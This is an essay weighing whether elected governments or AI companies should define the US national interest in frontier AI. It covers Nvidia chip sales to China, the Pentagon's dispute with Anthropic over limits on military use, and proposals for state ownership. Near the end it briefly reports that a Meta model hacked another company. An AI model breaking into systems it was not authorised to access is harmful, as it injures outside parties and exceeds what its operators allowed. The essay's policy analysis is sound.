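# Whether governments or companies should define the national interest in frontier AI competition

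## What the national interest means and which AI decisions depend on it

The United States has to decide whether its companies may sell advanced AI chips to China. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on December 3, 2026, the leading seller and a senior senator each claimed to speak for the country. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said the nation does best when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said the race for AI is "not simply about market share" but about American sovereignty and dominance (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

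Disputes of this kind are common in the politics of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building them. Governments ran many earlier strategic technologies as public programs, but private companies build frontier AI. Jessica Brandt, a former US intelligence official, points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Three Issues at the Heart of Congress’s Jensen Huang Hearings* (2026) that this leaves the US government dependent on firms it neither funds nor directs, although it still answers for the security consequences of what they do. Companies and officials both make competitiveness claims, arguing for or against a policy on the grounds that it will strengthen or weaken the country against a rival. Many of these claims rest on the race narrative, the idea that the United States and China are racing to build the most powerful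 AI and that the winner will gain lasting dominance. Nearly all of them appeal to the national interest, which is what is good for a country as a whole rather than for one group within it. People have disputed what that good includes since long before AI.

### The concept and its critics

People have long distrusted the term "national interest." *The National Interest in International Relations Theory* recounts that the historian Charles Beard, in a 1934 study of American diplomatic records, stressed how often particular groups had presented their own economic interests as the nation's.

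Hans Morgenthau, who did more than any other scholar to make the national interest central to American thinking about foreign policy after the Second World War, conceded that special interests try to pass for it. He argued that this misuse does not invalidate the idea and only obliges people to separate the misuse from the facts (Morgenthau, 1980). *The Reality of the National Interest* (1980) argues that without an objective national interest there could be no correct or false views on foreign policy, only preferences and the power to impose them. His example was Britain, which tried for four centuries to preserve the balance of power in Europe. He argued that the policy survived changes in ruling classes, ideologies and economic interests because anyone who thought rationally about British security had to arrive at it. *Six Principles of Political Realism* (1978) defines interest in terms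 of power, and power as anything that establishes and maintains the control of some people over others.

So Morgenthau would call a policy a national rather than a sectional interest if a rational guardian of the country's power would want it, whoever held office and whoever profited. He thought motives were a poor guide to this, since Neville Chamberlain had better motives than Winston Churchill but a much worse foreign policy. Morgenthau was writing about statesmen, but if his point applies to this debate, Nvidia's profit from chip sales does not refute Huang's case, and a senator's patriotism does not support the opposite one. The point applies only partly, because a listener who cannot check a speaker's facts has good reason to ask about the speaker's motives, even though the merits of the policy may not depend on them.

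Morgenthau's definition of interest as power is also hard to apply to AI. He held that the content of interest and power varies with the political and cultural setting, and that nations may pursue almost any goal. Britain worked out that content over four centuries of practice, but AI has no such record. People who agree that power is the measure still disagree on whether the United States gains more of it by withholding chips from China or by having China depend on them.

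Arnold Wolfers (1952), in *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol*, warned that a formula as vague as "national interest" may allow everyone to give a favoured policy "an attractive and possibly deceptive name". Whoever invokes it puts the demands of the nation above those of individuals, of groups within the nation and of mankind, but beyond that it means very little. Wolfers noticed that although the St. Lawrence Seaway was primarily an economic project, its American defenders spoke mainly of its military value in wartime, while some opponents replied that an enemy could easily attack it. Arguments about AI policy can similarly present economic projects as matters of security.

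Wolfers defines security as the protection of values a nation already has, and a nation can have more or less of it. Each increase requires giving up something else the nation values, and past a certain point the added security is worth less than what is given up. A build-up can also defeat itself, since a rival may see defensive strength as a threat and respond in kind. A claim about national security is therefore incomplete until the speaker has said which values the policy protects, to what degree and by what means, and who must make sacrifices for it. Wolfers offers no formula for identifying the true national interest, but asking these questions will often reveal a sectional interest, because the answers show who gains from the policy and who bears the burden.

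Stephen Krasner, a political scientist, proposed in 1978 to infer the national interest from what the state persistently pursues. He examined American policy towards investments in foreign raw materials and looked for a consistent set of objectives among central decision makers. To count as the national interest, the objectives had to serve general aims rather than a particular group or the officials' own hold on power, and their ranking had to last. He found such a ranking, with competitive markets and low prices lowest, security of supply above them, and broad foreign policy goals highest. On this account, observers can identify a sectional interest when officials, over many cases, sacrifice it to something they rank higher.

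Krasner's method needs a long run of cases, but American policy on AI chips is only a few years old and has changed direction more than once. If the national interest is whatever the state persistently seeks, the state also cannot be persistently wrong about it, so the method decides the question in the government's favor by definition. An essay in American Affairs avoids this problem by tracing the national interest to relations of authority and representation inside a country rather than to pressure from its rivals. The national interest then depends partly on how well representatives represent the public.

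### Four jobs inside one word

"Defining" the national interest can mean choosing a country's ends, establishing the facts that bear on them, choosing the means, or deciding individual cases. A company has far more standing in some of these tasks than in others, as shown by the sale to Chinese buyers of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip though not the company's most advanced.

The goals include a weaker Chinese military, prosperous American firms, influence over China's AI industry and a lower risk of conflict. The country can't fully achieve all of them, so someone must decide how much revenue it should give up for how much safety. Expertise in chip design doesn't help with that decision, so Nvidia can argue for an answer like any other party but has no special standing to settle it. Huang accepted this when he told the senators that the government sets policy and Nvidia's job is to comply.

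Huang's case also depends on a causal claim, summarised in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), that sales keep China dependent on American technology while bans force Chinese rivals to improve. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, holds that China will build its own chip industry in any event, and that sales merely help China during the years this takes. Kyle Chan, a China specialist, says in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) that export controls, the legal limits on selling such technology abroad, slow Chinese developers in the near term but push Chinese policymakers towards self-reliance in the longer term. If Chan is right, Huang and Amodei have each described part of what happens, and much of their disagreement is about how to weigh a delay now against a stronger competitor later,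 which is again a question about ends.

Nvidia is potentially a good source on such matters because it sees orders, customers and competing products at first hand. It told the Securities and Exchange Commission in August 2026 that the Chinese government had restricted sales of some H200 products, The Korea Times reports. This is useful evidence against Huang's own theory, since a government that limits its purchases is evidently trying not to become dependent. But companies do not always share the information they are well placed to have. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) lists basic facts that Huang said he did not recall or know, including how many AI chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that US authorities suspect of smuggling.

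The government can ban the sale outright, presume that it will refuse a licence, or consider each application under conditions. The Commerce Department chose the last course in a rule of January 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). A seller can give useful advice on the conditions because it knows which ones a buyer can meet or dodge, but advising also gives it a chance to weaken them. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) draws on a congressional summary of testimony by Nvidia's lawyer, Tim Teter. According to the summary, Commerce showed Nvidia its draft conditions, Nvidia asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps two other Chinese companies for comments, and Teter then presented the Chinese companies' position to US agencies on a call. It is unclear whether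 Commerce adopted any of their edits. The department replied that its agencies have long discussed proposed conditions with licence applicants.

The remaining decisions concern individual export applications. By May 11, 2026, Commerce had approved 21 applications to sell a total of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to House committee figures reported by the Associated Press. That is about a quarter of the chips the two firms had asked to sell, and not every approval led to a sale. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon has identified as having ties to the Chinese military. An applicant can supply evidence about its customer, but it cannot judge its own case, and it lacks the intelligence that a government may have on the buyer.

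### What counts as winning

Huang told the senators that America must win the AI competition, and Scott told them that there will be a winner, but neither said how anyone could tell when it had been won. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) found the same gap in both Chinese and American national strategy. People who talk of winning usually mean one of four things, and policies that serve one can damage another.

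Some people take the national interest to mean military advantage. On this view, if advanced AI gives a decisive edge in cyberattack or strategy, a government should treat it much like other arms. It should guard its best models and keep chips from its rival and from third countries where buyers might smuggle them to that rival. This definition makes the H200 sale hard to defend, regardless of the revenue.

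Others mean economic gain, the higher output and incomes that come from using AI throughout the economy. David Edelman, who worked on technology policy in the Obama White House, argues in the Brookings discussion that power lies in this widespread use, not in the top score on a benchmark. On this view, electricity and low prices matter more than secrecy. He says some American companies privately admit to using Chinese open models, which anyone can download and run, because they cost about 5% as much as their American counterparts. If the national interest means economic gain at home, that saving is good for the United States even though a rival supplied the models.

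For someone who counts worldwide use of American technology, it is a loss. This meaning is the closest to Huang's, and AI Frontiers finds a version of it in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which concentrates on market share. This view supports exports, sometimes with conditions. The Biden administration's chip export rules, since rescinded, for example, used access to chips to draw other countries to the American side. Bill Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, adds that AI systems carry values, and that Chinese regulations require frontier systems to uphold "core socialist values". Drexel wants American systems to spread among allies and developing countries, but he also wants American firms to do less to help China. The two aims can conflict in a single sale. If Nvidia sells a chip to a Chinese developer, the worldwide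 share of American chips rises, but the share of American models may fall if the developer uses the chip to build a cheaper competitor. A chip maker and a model developer can therefore both sincerely favour American leadership but want opposite rules.

The remaining meaning is reaching superhuman AI first. Chan describes American developers as intensely focused on artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do any cognitive task a human can, and on systems that go beyond it, whereas China mostly wants to use AI in factories, hospitals and government offices. A country that wants to be first should speed up its own developers, build data centres quickly and deny chips to its rival, even at a high commercial cost. How much it gains depends on whether its lead lasts. Drexel doubts that it would, since Chinese developers tend to trail by months, and notes that the American monopoly on nuclear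 weapons lasted four years. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* reported in May 2026 that a Commerce Department analysis put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind the American frontier. But a lead of that length is worth more when the frontier moves faster, and it would be worth most if AI systems came to speed up the research that improves them.

### Who takes part

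The same vagueness affects many decisions besides chip exports, such as whether states may regulate AI, how fast to build power plants for data centres, whether to agree on safety rules with China, and on what terms the armed forces may use a company's models.

Model developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train the frontier systems. Along with the Trump administration, they have pushed for a single federal standard, arguing that conflicting state laws would slow them down, although Axios notes that OpenAI and Anthropic also backed an Illinois bill that would require safety reports. They also disagree about China. In the same week of May 2026, an OpenAI executive proposed a global system of AI governance that could include China, and Anthropic called for stricter export controls. Chip makers, chiefly Nvidia and AMD in the United States, have revenue at stake in every decision about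 who may buy their chips. Investors pay for the data centres and gain when AI companies rise in value. Edelman observes that much of the money comes from established technology companies and some from pension funds, so many ordinary savers now have a stake in the industry. This makes the industry's interest harder to separate from the national interest.

In government, the White House sets policy direction and can reverse it. Congress writes the laws and questions the officials who carry them out. The Pentagon buys AI and keeps the list of companies with Chinese military ties. In 2026 it went to court with Anthropic over the limits the company places on military use of its models. The Commerce Department promotes American business and licenses exports through its Bureau of Industry and Security. It also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models.

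These bodies do not always agree on what the country needs. Commerce approved chip sales to buyers on the Pentagon's list. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20, 2026 that sales of older Nvidia chips to China needed no further restriction. Less than two weeks later, Scott told the Banking Committee that if advanced chips were going to China, that had to stop.

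## The case for leaving the decision to elected governments

Bessent and Scott cannot both be right about chip sales, but their disagreement does not undermine the view that elected governments should define the national interest. Its supporters claim that a government has the right to decide such questions, and it can have that right even if it decides some of them badly.

### Who may bind the country

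A decision about defence or exports binds everyone in a country, including those who disagree with it. On this view, only a body those people have authorised through an election may make such a decision, so owning or running a company is not enough. *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* (Gantt, 2026) makes this argument most fully. Gantt, a Harvard law student, agrees with the two limits Anthropic placed on military use of its Claude models, which ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons, and he accepts that the company had a legal right to set them. But he argues that setting them was not Anthropic's proper role, because nobody elected its leaders, their values may differ from the public's, and the public cannot hold them to account for the terms they impose.

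Voters can also take a government's authority back. In a post reproduced in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, Palmer Luckey, whose company Anduril sells weapons to the Pentagon, stressed the right to "elect and unelect" those who make such decisions. He added that limits which sound simple leave hard questions open, such as what counts as autonomous, or whether protecting an asset during an offensive is defensive. If a supplier's contract sets the limits, the supplier gets a say in how those questions are answered.

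A government must answer for defence, jobs, allies and rights together, whereas a company can concentrate on one of them. Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, thinks Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has done this in arguing for limits on chip sales to China. Thompson argues that China has a strong reason to leave Taiwan alone as long as it needs chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and that cutting China off would leave it with less to lose from a war that destroyed TSMC. Thompson may be wrong about Beijing, but a president's job, unlike an AI developer's, includes weighing peace in Taiwan against an American lead in AI.

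Governments also have intelligence about their adversaries and their own operations that companies lack, so a company may end up writing rules for operations it cannot see. Gantt points out that Anthropic almost certainly cannot monitor how the Pentagon uses Claude in some classified settings.

If all this is right, giving a supplier a veto over military operations would move defence policy into unelected hands. In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, observes that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the Pentagon an F-35 and then say which missions it could fly. He asks readers who side with Anthropic to imagine a different president in 2029 and a different company, Elon Musk's xAI, refusing to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. Surely that president should be free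 to drop xAI. The example helps separate the question of who should decide from whether one likes the people now deciding.

### Any lawful use

The Pentagon turned this reasoning into a purchasing rule. In a memorandum of January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days (Department of War, 2026). He also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Anthropic's July 2025 contract contained such constraints, and the same administration had accepted them.

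Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, defended the rule in February. He told reporters that Congress writes bills, the president signs them and agencies write regulations, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). He argued that a company that adds policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed" takes over their work.

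He also made a practical argument. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to 'cross the Rubicon' on military AI* (2026), he gives the example of a hypersonic missile launched from China, with 90 seconds to shoot it down. By his account, quoted in SecurityWeek, he put such cases to Anthropic during three months of negotiation, and the company offered an exception for each. He concluded that exceptions would not work, because he could not predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years. He told Fortune (2026) that he feared a guardrail or a refusal might stop the software during a fight. Claude was until recently the only AI model authorised for classified settings, so the Pentagon had nothing to replace it with.

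Accounts differ on how Anthropic would have behaved in an emergency. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* reports a defence official's claim that Amodei, asked about an incoming nuclear missile, said the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said it had agreed to missile defence. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons. Each side was apparently willing to concede on the uses that worried the other, but they disagreed about who would have the final say.

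"Any lawful use" combines two claims. The first is that the government, not its suppliers, decides how the armed forces use their tools, and the second is that the government should accept no limit beyond existing law. Someone can accept the first and reject the second, since a government can choose to bind itself by contract. Rob Wiblin (2026), who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, suggests that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome contractual limits as a check on a less scrupulous successor. Michael's argument about authority supports only the first claim. For the second he needs the argument about unpredictable uses, which is about prudence rather than democracy.

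The familiar analogies have a similar weakness. A mechanic can declare a fighter jet unfit to fly, even though, as an op-ed in The Washington Times (2026) notes, nobody asks the mechanic who tunes it to approve its flight path. Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons was largely a judgement about fitness. He said that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons, but that the weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. Hegseth takes the opposite view of the danger in his memorandum, arguing that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that AI systems do not reliably do what their operators intend. An elected government has the authority to take that gamble, but being elected gives it no special knowledge of how likely the gamble is to fail.

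### Companies advise, government decides

When Anthropic refused the new terms, Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. This finding, that a supplier endangers national security, bars the company from certain government work. Several people who accept the Pentagon's principle condemned the penalty. Gantt calls it "a brazen abuse of power". Rozenshtein doubts that it was legal and thinks the simple answer was for Anthropic to keep its limits and the Pentagon to find another vendor.

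In the moderate version of this view, companies may advise, warn and decline to sell, while elected institutions decide how the state uses its power. Rozenshtein wants Congress to make the rules, because neither a chief executive's ethics nor a defence secretary's politics will last. Congress could specify which AI systems the military may buy, what companies must or must not build into them, and what the public is entitled to know about their use. Rosen, who is at Oxford, takes a similar position in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*. She says that contracts cannot substitute for governance, and applies this to OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon as well as Anthropic's, since the parties negotiated OpenAI's safeguards hastily, in private and without congressional oversight.

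Companies can also easily withdraw the limits they set. Gantt cites Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules on when a model is too dangerous to deploy, which it has since loosened. Jared Kaplan, one of its leaders, explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Gantt expects shareholders to add to the pressure once Anthropic sells stock to the public.

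Thompson defends the government on different grounds. Amodei has compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson says that if AI is that powerful, no state will tolerate a private company that keeps control of it, and Anthropic must either accept a subordinate position or expect the government to destroy it or remove its chief. Wiblin answers that this may predict what powerful states do without justifying it. He adds that a government with this fear would have acted against the whole industry, but this one punished one company and signed with its rivals. Thompson's argument also works equally well for unelected governments, so it gives no reason to prefer elected ones. Thompson says he would rather see the power with a democratically elected president and Congress, but he needs Luckey's argument to justify that preference.

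### How far the premises hold

Michael describes lawmaking as beginning with Congress, but Congress has done little on military AI. Rozenshtein finds some reporting requirements and governance structures but no substantive rules on which applications the armed forces may pursue. The main American policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires rigorous testing before deployment, but Rosen points out that it is an internal Pentagon policy, not a statute. Michael's own department therefore wrote, and could rewrite, most of the existing limits he cites on autonomous weapons. In February 2026, just as the talks were due to end, four senior senators sent a letter urging both sides to keep talking. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* complains that "some men in a room" were setting the terms.

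The executive does not always represent public opinion, either. Wiblin cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which almost twice as many Americans would let AI companies limit how the armed forces use their products as would let the military use them as it chooses. A defender can reply that a poll gives Anthropic no authority, and that a majority in favour of limits is a reason for Congress to enact them. A defender can also reply that when Congress is silent, the decision falls to a president whom voters chose. Both replies are sound, but a defender who makes them concedes that Anthropic's terms displaced the discretion of one branch of government, which is a lesser offence than overriding a democratic decision.

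The word "lawful" is a bigger problem. Amodei's example is that the government may buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Officials could always do this, but they lacked the staff to make much use of the records. Elly Rostoum of the think tank CEPA imagines a linguist at the National Security Agency (NSA) who understands all 22 Arabic dialects. The agency would save such a rare person for its most important targets, whereas an AI system could process every dialect at once. The shortage of people helped limit surveillance that the law allowed, and AI removes that limit without any change in the law. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, reports that Anthropic asked for a clause against bulk collection of Americans' publicly available information and that the Pentagon refused.

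Thompson concedes much of this. He admits to "tremendous discomfort" about AI surveillance, and he notes that Edward Snowden's disclosures showed the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, interpreting its legal powers aggressively. He wants new laws and stronger oversight. Critics call that fanciful with the present Congress, but Gantt responds that Congress has acted before. It passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 after the Church Committee exposed domestic spying by the CIA and FBI, and it amended the act in 2008 after further revelations about the NSA. Gantt fears that limits set by companies would weaken the public pressure that produces such laws.

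The history supports Gantt less than he suggests. In both cases the law came after the surveillance, and only because somebody exposed it. The 2008 amendments also created Section 702, which lets the government compel telecom companies to help it target foreigners abroad. Rostoum notes that this surveillance sometimes collects Americans' communications too. The public learned about the Pentagon's terms in 2026 because a company openly refused them. Gantt has a good point about limits that a department accepts quietly, but an open refusal seems more likely to start the democratic process than to replace it.

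A voter gets one choice to cover AI, prices, immigration and everything else, so a government can ignore majority opinion on AI at little risk. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) cites a September poll in which most respondents, including Trump voters, favoured an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence. Trump's accord with developers placed outside evaluators in their laboratories but let the work continue. Gantt responds that people can take a department's failure to restrain itself into account when they vote. This gives the public only weak control, but it has no vote at all on who runs Anthropic.

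The government's special knowledge is a reason to let it decide, but secrecy weakens the case because voters cannot judge a decision if they may not see the grounds for it. The more a policy rests on classified intelligence, the more the public has to trust what the government says, much as a regulator has to trust what a company tells it. The duty to weigh all the interests together also falls on the government as a whole, not on each department. Rosen notes that the action against Anthropic left NATO and other allies unsure whether they could keep using shared systems that contain Claude.

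The strength of a private veto depends on the market. While Claude was the only model cleared for classified work, Anthropic's terms constrained the Pentagon. Once OpenAI and xAI had signed, those terms were closer to an ordinary condition of sale. Even before that, according to Wiblin, the contract did not let Anthropic cut the military off suddenly. Rozenshtein takes the ease of switching suppliers as proof that only legislation can restrain the government. That ease also means that a company which declines to sell takes very little authority from the government. Elected legislatures also left American companies free to decline in most cases, whereas Chinese law, Rostoum says, requires firms to support the state's objectives.

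### State direction and ownership

A stronger version of the view holds that government should direct frontier development itself, or own it. Its best-known statement is *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who went on to run a hedge fund. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2027 or 2028 because, he wrote, "No startup can handle superintelligence." Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* quotes him as a "big believer in the American private sector" who made an exception for this technology and trusted American checks and balances because they had held for over 200 years. Fortune (2025) likens his ambition for the essay to George Kennan's "Long Telegram", which alerted American officials to the Soviet threat.

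In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like" AGI programme its top recommendation. MeriTalk reports that the commission wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for the work. The government would have paid private companies to build the technology, an arrangement less like the Manhattan Project than the name suggests. Martina and Tong (2024) reported for Reuters that the commission gave no specific investment strategies. They also noted that Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who told them China was racing towards AGI, advised the chief executive of Palantir, a software company that sells to the military. The commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) opens instead with a proposal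 for a single agency to enforce export controls and sanctions.

By 2026 calls for public control were coming from well beyond those worried about China, and many of the calls concerned money and domestic power. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on certain AI companies, payable in stock. A public fund would hold the shares, vote them, take board seats and pay dividends to citizens, according to Daily Maverick's *The surprising new socialist inclinations of Big Tech* (2026). Dolan, in *Automatic for the people?*, reports that Trump found the idea of public stakes "very interesting" and that officials had held early talks with AI companies, including with OpenAI's Sam Altman, about ceding shares voluntarily. The government had already taken a 10% stake in the chip maker Intel. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* reports that Altman has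 said it might be better if AGI were a government project, though he thought this unlikely on the current path.

Others would go further. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, calls control of AI "a sovereignty question" and wants the government to seize the companies without compensation, using the Defense Production Act, which gives it powers over private industry. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) propose that, if the markets do reject the two companies, the government should turn their research into national laboratories under congressional oversight and run their computing like a public utility. From the right, the Townhall article calls on the president to get each developer to commit at least 75% of its computing power to serving businesses, researchers and the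 public, which would direct the companies without the government buying a share.

Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* describes non-voting shares, which would give the public income but no authority. It also mentions a golden share, which would let the government veto decisions that threaten public safety. Only authority affects who defines the national interest, and ownership can make the government worse at using it. Schneier and Sanders's earlier essay, *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (2026), argued that companies would give up stock because they expected to get back more in favourable policy. A government that profits when Nvidia or OpenAI rises in value is a worse judge of what either company tells it. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* cites findings by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that state-owned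 firms suffer political interference and can become channels for patronage.

The agency that Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose would avoid the first problem because it would have no shareholders. The second is harder to avoid, since an agency building frontier AI would answer to whichever administration was in office, and no independent company would be left to refuse that administration. Aschenbrenner trusted checks and balances to address this. But he expected the project to finish "somewhere in a SCIF", a secure facility for classified work, which voters cannot enter and few members of Congress would see.

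## The case for giving companies a large say

Executives at the leading AI companies ask for a strong influence on the rules the state adopts and for freedom to set terms on their own products, but none of the companies claims a right to overrule an elected government. The executives offer three arguments: that developers know the technology better than any official, that the country gains when its leading firms win, and that a firm may refuse to supply what it thinks harmful, as a person may. Someone can accept one and reject the others. A company may turn down a contract even if it knows nothing about China, and its interests may be opposed to the country's however much it knows about AI.

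### What developers know

Amodei made the argument from knowledge in a CBS interview in February 2026. Asked whether Anthropic knew better than the Pentagon, he said it did not, but that it was "a good judge of what our models can do reliably", according to a transcript in The Singju Post (2026). He thought Congress should settle the matter in the long run, but said that for now developers "see this technology on the front line". When the interviewer drew a comparison with Boeing, Amodei answered that a general understands aircraft because they have been around for a long time, while the computation that goes into AI models doubles every four months.

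Developers see some things first because they watch a model's abilities appear during training and often use it before release. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, reports that AI agents can now do some research tasks that would take skilled researchers several days. He says that OpenAI now supports some California bills it did not previously endorse, because of the recent jump in capabilities. An official who relied on public models would have learned of that jump later.

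The CBS interviewer pointed out a weakness in this argument. If AI keeps advancing at this pace, the government will never catch up, so letting companies set the limits until it does would mean letting them do so indefinitely. Amodei replied that "there's only catching up once", because the issues are few. But new abilities tend to bring new issues. Anthropic had two limits on military use in February, OpenAI had three, and by September Lehane was asking for rules on AI systems that improve themselves.

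Companies could also share what they know. In his August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposes that developers lend the government engineers and give it intermediate checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. Officials would then have much of the developers' knowledge and less reason to defer to them.

The companies' expertise has not led them to agree on policy, either. Zuckerberg warns that delaying American releases "even by a month" could put the country's lead at risk. A month later, Lehane called for mandatory safety requirements and shared standards on when development should slow or stop. On chips, Huang said in May 2025 that "export control was a failure" (Dyos, 2025, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*). Zuckerberg thinks the controls have slowed foreign laboratories and wants to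 keep them, and Amodei wants strong ones. Nvidia sells chips, while Meta and Anthropic need them and compete with Chinese developers, so each company's position on chips is at least convenient for it.

These recommendations also depend on how China will behave, and training models doesn't teach anyone that. To know how damaging a month's delay would be, Zuckerberg would have to know how quickly Chinese laboratories could use it and what Beijing would do with a lead. Developers have some evidence from Chinese customers and from attacks on their systems. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has stopped cyberattacks sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party that tried to misuse Claude. This is useful evidence of what some attackers did, but it reveals little about what China's leaders intend. Intelligence agencies and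 scholars of China are better placed to judge those intentions.

Executives make ordinary mistakes outside their field. Zuckerberg writes that countries like China bring more than a gigawatt of nuclear capacity online every other week. That would be at least 26 gigawatts a year, but China's whole nuclear fleet, built since the 1980s, came to only about 60 gigawatts in 2025. He may well be right that China builds power plants faster than the United States, but his experience running Meta gives the claim no extra weight.

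Lawmakers can overlook the limits of a witness's expertise and the doubts the witness expressed. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, at which the technology industry supplied most of the testimony. At the first, Altman said that OpenAI hoped its tools would one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems could not. At the second, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Another witness, the chief executive of DeepMedia AI, warned senators against copying China's approach to regulation and cited a law professor's book that the senators could have consulted directly.

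Leach also thinks the industry taught senators to see AI as unstoppable, but the evidence for this is weaker. Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that nobody could put the genie back in the bottle, and the Nvidia executive Leach quotes didn't use the same image until the third hearing.

### What was good for General Motors

According to the argument from shared interest, a government has its own reasons to help companies whose success strengthens the country, even if those companies are not wise or public-spirited. Huang defended chip sales to China on these grounds, calling the presence of American technology there "the best benefit to United States", Gizmodo reported. Altman said that enforcing the supply chain risk designation against Anthropic, a competitor, would be "very bad for our industry and our country", according to Fortune (2026). Zuckerberg writes that American communities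 will be safer and richer if the United States and its allies lead in AI, and that the country must therefore build energy and data centres faster. Meta's capital budget for 2026 is $145 billion, largely for data centres, CBS News reported in *5 takeaways from Zuckerberg's essay on his vision for superintelligence*. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture firm backs many AI companies, argued in *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024) that American technological supremacy depends on start-ups and that bad government policy is the main threat to them.

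People usually misquote the best-known statement of this argument. On January 15, 1953, the Senate Armed Services Committee questioned Charles Wilson, the president of General Motors, about his nomination as secretary of defense. Senator Robert Hendrickson asked whether he could make a decision that was in the government's interest but extremely adverse to the company. Wilson said he could, but that he could not conceive of such a case because for years he had thought "what was good for our country was good for General Motors, and vice versa", according to the transcript (Library of Congress, 2016). The hearing was private, and reporters heard only that Wilson had said "What's good for General Motors is good for the country" (Conversable Economist, 2012).

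Wilson's actual sentence first says that what is good for the country is good for General Motors, which is easy to believe because prosperous Americans buy more cars. The case for AI companies depends on his "vice versa", the claim that what is good for the company is good for the country. That was fairly plausible for General Motors, which The American Prospect describes as the world's biggest manufacturer at the time, and most of whose workers and customers were American. The senators still did not rely on it. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, Wilson agreed under pressure from the committee to sell his General Motors stock, worth more than $2.5 million. A company that advises the government on AI cannot remove its conflict of interest this way, because it cannot divest from itself.

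Foreign sales are the clearest case in which the interests of an AI company and its country may differ. In October 2025, Huang complained that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to nothing, and that American policy had "caused America to lose one of the largest markets in the world" (Fortune, 2025). But the market was Nvidia's, and the country lost some tax revenue and perhaps some influence over Chinese developers. The country has to weigh that loss against what China's armed forces and AI companies would have done with the chips, while Nvidia is paid whatever the buyer does with them. By contrast, Amodei says that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, and that it has defended America's lead even against its own "short-term interest". If he is right, Anthropic acted in the country's interest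 at its own expense, at least for a while.

A company's interests also differ from the country's when other people bear the risk. A developer that releases a model early collects the revenue, but if something goes wrong, much of the harm falls on outsiders. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore take more risk than the country should want. Chan and Ortutay (2026) observed in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the essay came out days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company. Lehane proposes requiring developers to notify victims promptly when a model breaks into their systems, which would help the victims limit the damage but would not by itself make the developer pay for it.

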